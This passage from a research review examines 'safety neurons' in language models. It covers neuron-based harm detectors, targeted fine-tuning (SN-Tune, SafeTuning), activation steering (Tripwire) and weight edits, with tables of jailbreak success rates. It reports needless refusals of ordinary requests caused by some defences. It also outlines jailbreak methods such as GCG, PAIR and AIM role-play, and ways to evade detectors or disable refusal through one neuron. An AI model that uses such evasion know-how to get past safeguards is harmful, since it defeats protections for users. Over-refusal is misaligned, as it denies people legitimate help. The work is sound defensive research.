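An accuracy of 79.4% is well above the 61.5% from always guessing the more common label. But with 1,500 neurons, the random sets did slightly better than the safety neurons on three of the four collections, so information about whether the answer will be harmful seems to be available in many parts of the model. Choosing safety neurons helps mainly when the classifier can use only a few neurons.

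The researchers also trained a version of the classifier on HH-RLHF-Harmless and made the model refuse whenever the classifier predicted harm. The remaining answers had lower average cost scores, even in models that had already had safety training. This is a weak test because any classifier that does better than guessing will remove more harmful answers than safe ones. All the prompts also came from collections meant to provoke harmful answers, so the test couldn't show how often the safeguard would block ordinary requests.

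Kazemi and colleagues built a detector for harmful prompts from one neuron, the same neuron that can disable refusal when forced to an extreme value. The detector flags a prompt if the neuron's activation passes a threshold. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta, on the harmful and harmless prompts of XSTest. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The neuron in Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.969, and Llama Guard reached 0.975.

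The neuron and Llama Guard were both 90.2% accurate but made different mistakes. The neuron caught 95% of the harmful prompts, compared with 83% for Llama Guard. Based on the reported precision, it also flagged about 34 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with around 10 for Llama Guard. The researchers chose the neuron's threshold to work best on XSTest itself, so its accuracy would probably be lower on new prompts. The neuron's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was above 0.9 in five of the other six models and 0.853 in the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B.

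Using the neuron as a detector requires little extra computation, because the model already computes its activation while reading the prompt. But if a jailbreak bypasses the model's refusal by keeping this neuron from activating, the detector will miss it too, whereas a separate classifier might not. Neither paper's main results include an attack designed to evade the detector.

### Training only the safety neurons

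Zhao and colleagues used the weight-row neurons from their ablation experiments in a training method called SN-Tune. It trains the model for one pass over 50 harmful questions paired with refusals and updates only the safety neurons' weights. Training takes two to four minutes.

The table shows the average attack success rate for harmful requests made directly and for three automated attacks. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model comply. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts, and PAIR has another language model keep rewriting the request until it works.

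| Model | Before | After SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2-7B base | 98.8 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 100 | 13.5 |
| Mistral-7B base | 100 | 13.8 |

Most scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics rose, and none fell by more than half a point. However, such tests can miss needless refusals. These are a real risk with SN-Tune because its training examples are all refusals, so training never rewards the model for continuing to help.

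The method is also sensitive to the amount of training. When the researchers trained the Llama-2 base model on the examples ten times instead of once, attack success fell to zero, but so did the model's score for general ability. Attack success is therefore a limited measure of safety, because a model that can no longer do anything also gets a perfect score.

Zhao and colleagues used a random control in the ablation tests but not for SN-Tune, where they did not train a random set of neurons on the same 50 examples. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from the choice of neurons and how much from the examples. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the researchers ran the attacks afresh against the trained models.

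Further training can undo the benefit, because fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data for ordinary tasks can still weaken refusal. Zhao and colleagues suspected that such training changes what they call foundation neurons, which their search selects when run on Wikipedia articles, and that some of these are also safety neurons. A variant of their method, RSN-Tune, trains only the safety neurons that are not foundation neurons.

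They then trained each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are the attack success rates:

| Model version | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 36 |
| Original, then GSM8K | 41 | 79 |
| SN-Tune, then GSM8K | 38 | 72 |
| RSN-Tune, then GSM8K | 26 | 41 |

SN-Tune had reduced Mistral's rate for direct requests to zero, so the mathematics training undid most of that gain. RSN-Tune preserved more safety, and the models learned almost as much mathematics. That supports the idea that the overlap matters. But even with RSN-Tune, Llama-2 went from refusing every request to answering a quarter of them. Zhao and colleagues think there were too few safety neurons outside the overlap to prevent this.

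*NeuroBreak* (2025), a tool for inspecting how jailbreaks work inside a model, also trains only the safety neurons. It trains them on jailbreak prompts that have already succeeded, each paired with a refusal built from a stock phrase and the name of the harm. Training takes under a minute for an 8-billion-parameter model. This could make it practical to patch jailbreaks as people find them, though the model would remain vulnerable to those not yet found.

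### SafeTuning

A separate team, Zhao, Ke and Huang (2025), developed a similar method for MLP neurons in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the length of its output vector. They then take the top 3% in each layer on harmful requests and exclude those that also rank highly on harmless ones.

Their method, SafeTuning, has the model write its own training examples. The researchers make the model refuse by pushing the selected neurons' activity towards its pattern on harmful requests, and they record 300 of these refusals. They then train the selected neurons and the weights that activate them on the recorded refusals. Using the model's own wording avoids teaching it an unfamiliar style of refusal.

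They tested two chat models on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used a random search for effective prompt endings and AIM, a fixed role-play prompt. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B before | Vicuna-7B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 33 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| PAIR | 66 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Random search | 95 | 13 | 69 | 1 |
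| AIM | 68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper calls the effect on ordinary usefulness negligible, which is true of Llama-2 but not quite of Vicuna. On 200 ordinary requests, a language model judge compared each answer with that of an older OpenAI model. Vicuna won 61.5% of these comparisons before training and 54.1% afterwards. The four other defences tested reduced its win rate more, to 41–47.5%. Ordinary requests rarely sound dangerous, though, so most of them would not reveal excessive caution.

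Training more neurons did not always help. In Vicuna, training less than 0.1% of the neurons improved safety. These were the top 1%, excluding those that also ranked highly on harmless requests. Much larger selections worked less well, possibly because more of the safety neurons overlapped with the harmless-request neurons and were excluded. As with SN-Tune, the main experiments don't include a random set of neurons for comparison or establish whether the attacks were new searches against the trained model.

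### Extending English safety to other languages

Zhang and colleagues did include a random set. They trained only the attention neurons they had identified as safety neurons for English, about 0.5% of each model's parameters. As training examples, they used the harmful requests and refusals from their search for those neurons, in English and translated into other languages. They wanted requests in those languages to activate more of the neurons that already produce refusals in English.

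As a control, they trained an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the average attack success rate across languages.

| Model and requests | Before | Random neurons trained | English safety neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 10.9 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 30.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 31.5 | 13.1 | 2.2 |
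| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 15.6 | 9.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 19.9 | 19.5 | 8.8 |

Training the safety neurons worked better than training random neurons every time, which is the best evidence in this section that the choice of neurons matters. The paper calls the improvement from random neurons marginal, but that is true only of Qwen on MultiJail. In Gemma and Llama, training random neurons produced 62–85% of the improvement that training safety neurons did. Most of the benefit in those two models therefore came from the training examples, regardless of which neurons were trained.

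The remaining difference may not be specific to safety either. Random neurons are a weak control here, as in the ablation tests, because most of them affect the model's output less than the selected neurons do.

The benefit extended to languages absent from the training examples. When the researchers left out Bengali, Llama's attack success rate on Bengali requests still fell from 66–73% to 13–15% on the two benchmarks. Training on English examples alone was much less reliable. On AdvBench-x, it raised Gemma's average attack success rate from 8% to 43%.

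Training all of the weights made Llama almost as safe, with a rate of 3.8% on MultiJail, but it severely damaged Gemma, whose MMLU score fell from 79% to 13%. Training only the safety neurons left Gemma's score at 79%. The size of the drop suggests that the settings for full training were poor, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of training a few neurons.

The paper gives example answers to harmless requests but doesn't report how often the model refuses them. Its two benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests in different languages, but not how well it would withstand someone searching for a way around the training.

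### Spreading safety across more neurons

Training the known safety neurons could make a model depend on them even more. SafeNeuron, a method that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, instead freezes these neurons during fine-tuning to distribute safe behaviour more broadly, according to Kazemi and colleagues. The model then has to learn anything new about refusing through other neurons.

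Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is above 3, and one neuron contributes 4 of a total of 6. Switching that neuron off leaves 2, and the model complies. If four neurons contribute 1.5 each instead, switching off any one of them leaves 4.5, and the model still refuses.

Spreading the signal across more neurons might not protect against Kazemi and colleagues' attack, because one neuron forced to an extreme value can still cancel what all the others contribute.

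Freezing may also recruit fewer new neurons than intended, because the frozen neurons still work and training has little to correct on requests the model already refuses. A good test of the method would repeat the search for safety neurons after training and switch off the ones it finds. Testing only the original neurons would show that the model had become less dependent on them, but an attacker could look for the new ones.

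### Activating safety neurons while the model runs

Tripwire, by Zhao and colleagues at Singapore Management University, requires no training. It holds selected neurons at the average activations they have on harmful requests, so that the model behaves as if it had received one. It counts each MLP neuron's gate and up outputs as two separate units.

The selection uses 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary instructions and 200 MMLU questions.

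1. Keep the units that are more active on average on harmful requests than on ordinary instructions.
2. Keep those for which a statistical test finds the difference too large to be chance.
3. Remove units that also respond strongly to MMLU questions.
4. Rank the rest by how well each one separates harmful from ordinary requests, and take the top 1,000 or 2,500 (twice as many in the largest model).

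Qwen2.5-7B has 1,060,864 units, so about 53,000 could pass the statistical test by chance at the usual 5% level, even if none of them distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Tripwire therefore uses a correction that limits false positives to an expected 5% of the units that pass.

This guarantee does not establish that a unit contributes to refusal, because a unit can respond differently to harmful requests without doing so. According to the paper, the two sets of prompts produce statistically different activations in almost every unit, so the test excludes few units and the final list depends mostly on the ranking and the chosen cutoff.

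For the MMLU step, the paper calculates how far a unit's average activation on MMLU lies between its averages on ordinary and harmful requests:

ρ = (MMLU − ordinary) / (harmful − ordinary)

If a unit averages 0.2 on ordinary instructions, 1.2 on harmful requests and 0.9 on MMLU, ρ is 0.7. Tripwire removes units with ρ above 0.5, so it would remove this one.

The defence has two versions. The gated version first runs a classifier on the selected units and activates them only if the classifier labels the request harmful. The permanent version changes the weights so that the units always have their harmful-request values. The table gives results for the larger sets of units. Attack success is an average over GCG, AutoDAN and two attacks that use models trained to write jailbreaks. The last two columns show how many ordinary requests from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, each version refused.

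| Model | Attack success, no defence | Gated | Permanent | Ordinary requests refused, gated | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 17.5 |

The undefended models refused no ordinary requests. The permanent version of Llama-3.1 refused nearly a third of them, and its quality score fell from 6.60 to 4.84 out of 10. The paper's headline claim that usefulness drops by only 0.5–5.3% applies to the gated version. The permanent version of Llama-3.1 had a better trade-off with 1,000 units, when 1.1% of attacks succeeded and it refused 8.8% of ordinary requests.

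The classifier therefore keeps the gated version usable, but it is also the obvious target for an attacker. The paper argues that no prompt can suppress the refusal signal, because Tripwire overwrites the activations directly. In the gated version, this holds only after the classifier flags a request, because a prompt that gets past the classifier reaches the unmodified model. The main experiments generated attacks for each model, but the paper doesn't say whether any were designed to fool the classifier or target the defended version.

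The paper compares Tripwire's neurons with larger sets chosen by the weights of a trained classifier, but not with a random set. In Llama-3.1, activating 10,811 classifier-chosen neurons made the model refuse 50% of ordinary requests, compared with 31.3% for Tripwire's 2,500. In Llama-2, the classifier's 3,589 neurons caused fewer needless refusals than Tripwire's 2,503 (8.8% compared with 15%), but also stopped fewer attacks.

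### Strengthening heads and neurons together

Chu and colleagues permanently change the weights of the attention heads and MLP neurons they identified as part of the refusal mechanism. They double the output of the top 3% of detection heads and refusal heads, and in some models also increase the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by half. The activations still depend on the prompt, unlike with Tripwire.

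They also repeated the GCG attack against the edited models, so this is the clearest test here of an attacker who can adapt. The table shows the safety rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests whose answers Llama Guard judged safe. The middle column comes from an earlier test that strengthened all three kinds of component. The permanent edit sometimes left out the neurons, so the last two columns are not perfectly comparable.

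| Model | Original | Strengthened, original attack | Permanently edited, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72 | 97 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 55 | 95 | 87 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 87 | 62 |
| Guanaco-7B | 6 | 45 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 89 | 70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 | 100 | 89 |

On average, strengthening the components raised the safety rate from 42% to 86% against the original attack, but only to about 70% when the attack could adapt to the edited models. The defence still helps, but testing it only on the original attack would have greatly overstated its benefit. Defences that report near-zero attack success without testing adaptive attacks could see a similar drop in safety rate.

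PAIR, which also adapts to the model's answers, remained effective against some of the edited models. The safety rate rose from 48% to 94% in Qwen3, but only from 4% to 20% in Qwen2.5 and from 0% to 6% in Guanaco.

The edit also made five of the six models more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On 1,000 such requests, their refusal rates rose by between 6.5 and 16.7 percentage points. Mistral's rose the most, from 31.6% to 48.3%. The paper calls these changes marginal, but a user would probably notice Mistral's. Llama-2's refusal rate fell from 69.4% to 64.2%.

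A stronger signal sometimes made a model less safe. In Llama-3, with the heads already strengthened, increasing the neurons' output further reduced the safety rate against GCG from 98% to 9%. Strengthening the neurons as well as the heads also reduced Llama-3's safety rate against ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a model trained to write jailbreaks, from 89% to 27%, although it helped in the other five models.

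Chu and colleagues did not strengthen random heads and neurons for comparison. That control would be especially useful because disrupting a model can also stop it from giving usable harmful answers. In Llama-2, the edit raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.6 to 18.4. A human reviewer judged 94% of a sample of answers from the edited models safe, compared with 68% from the original models, but the reviewer was told to count incoherent and off-topic answers as safe.

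SmoothLLM, an existing defence, gives similar protection without finding any safety neurons. It runs the model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt and combines the results. In a comparison on three models using GCG prompts, it reached an average safety rate of 97%, against 98% for the weight edit. The edit's main advantage was speed, since SmoothLLM took about six times as much computation as running the model normally.
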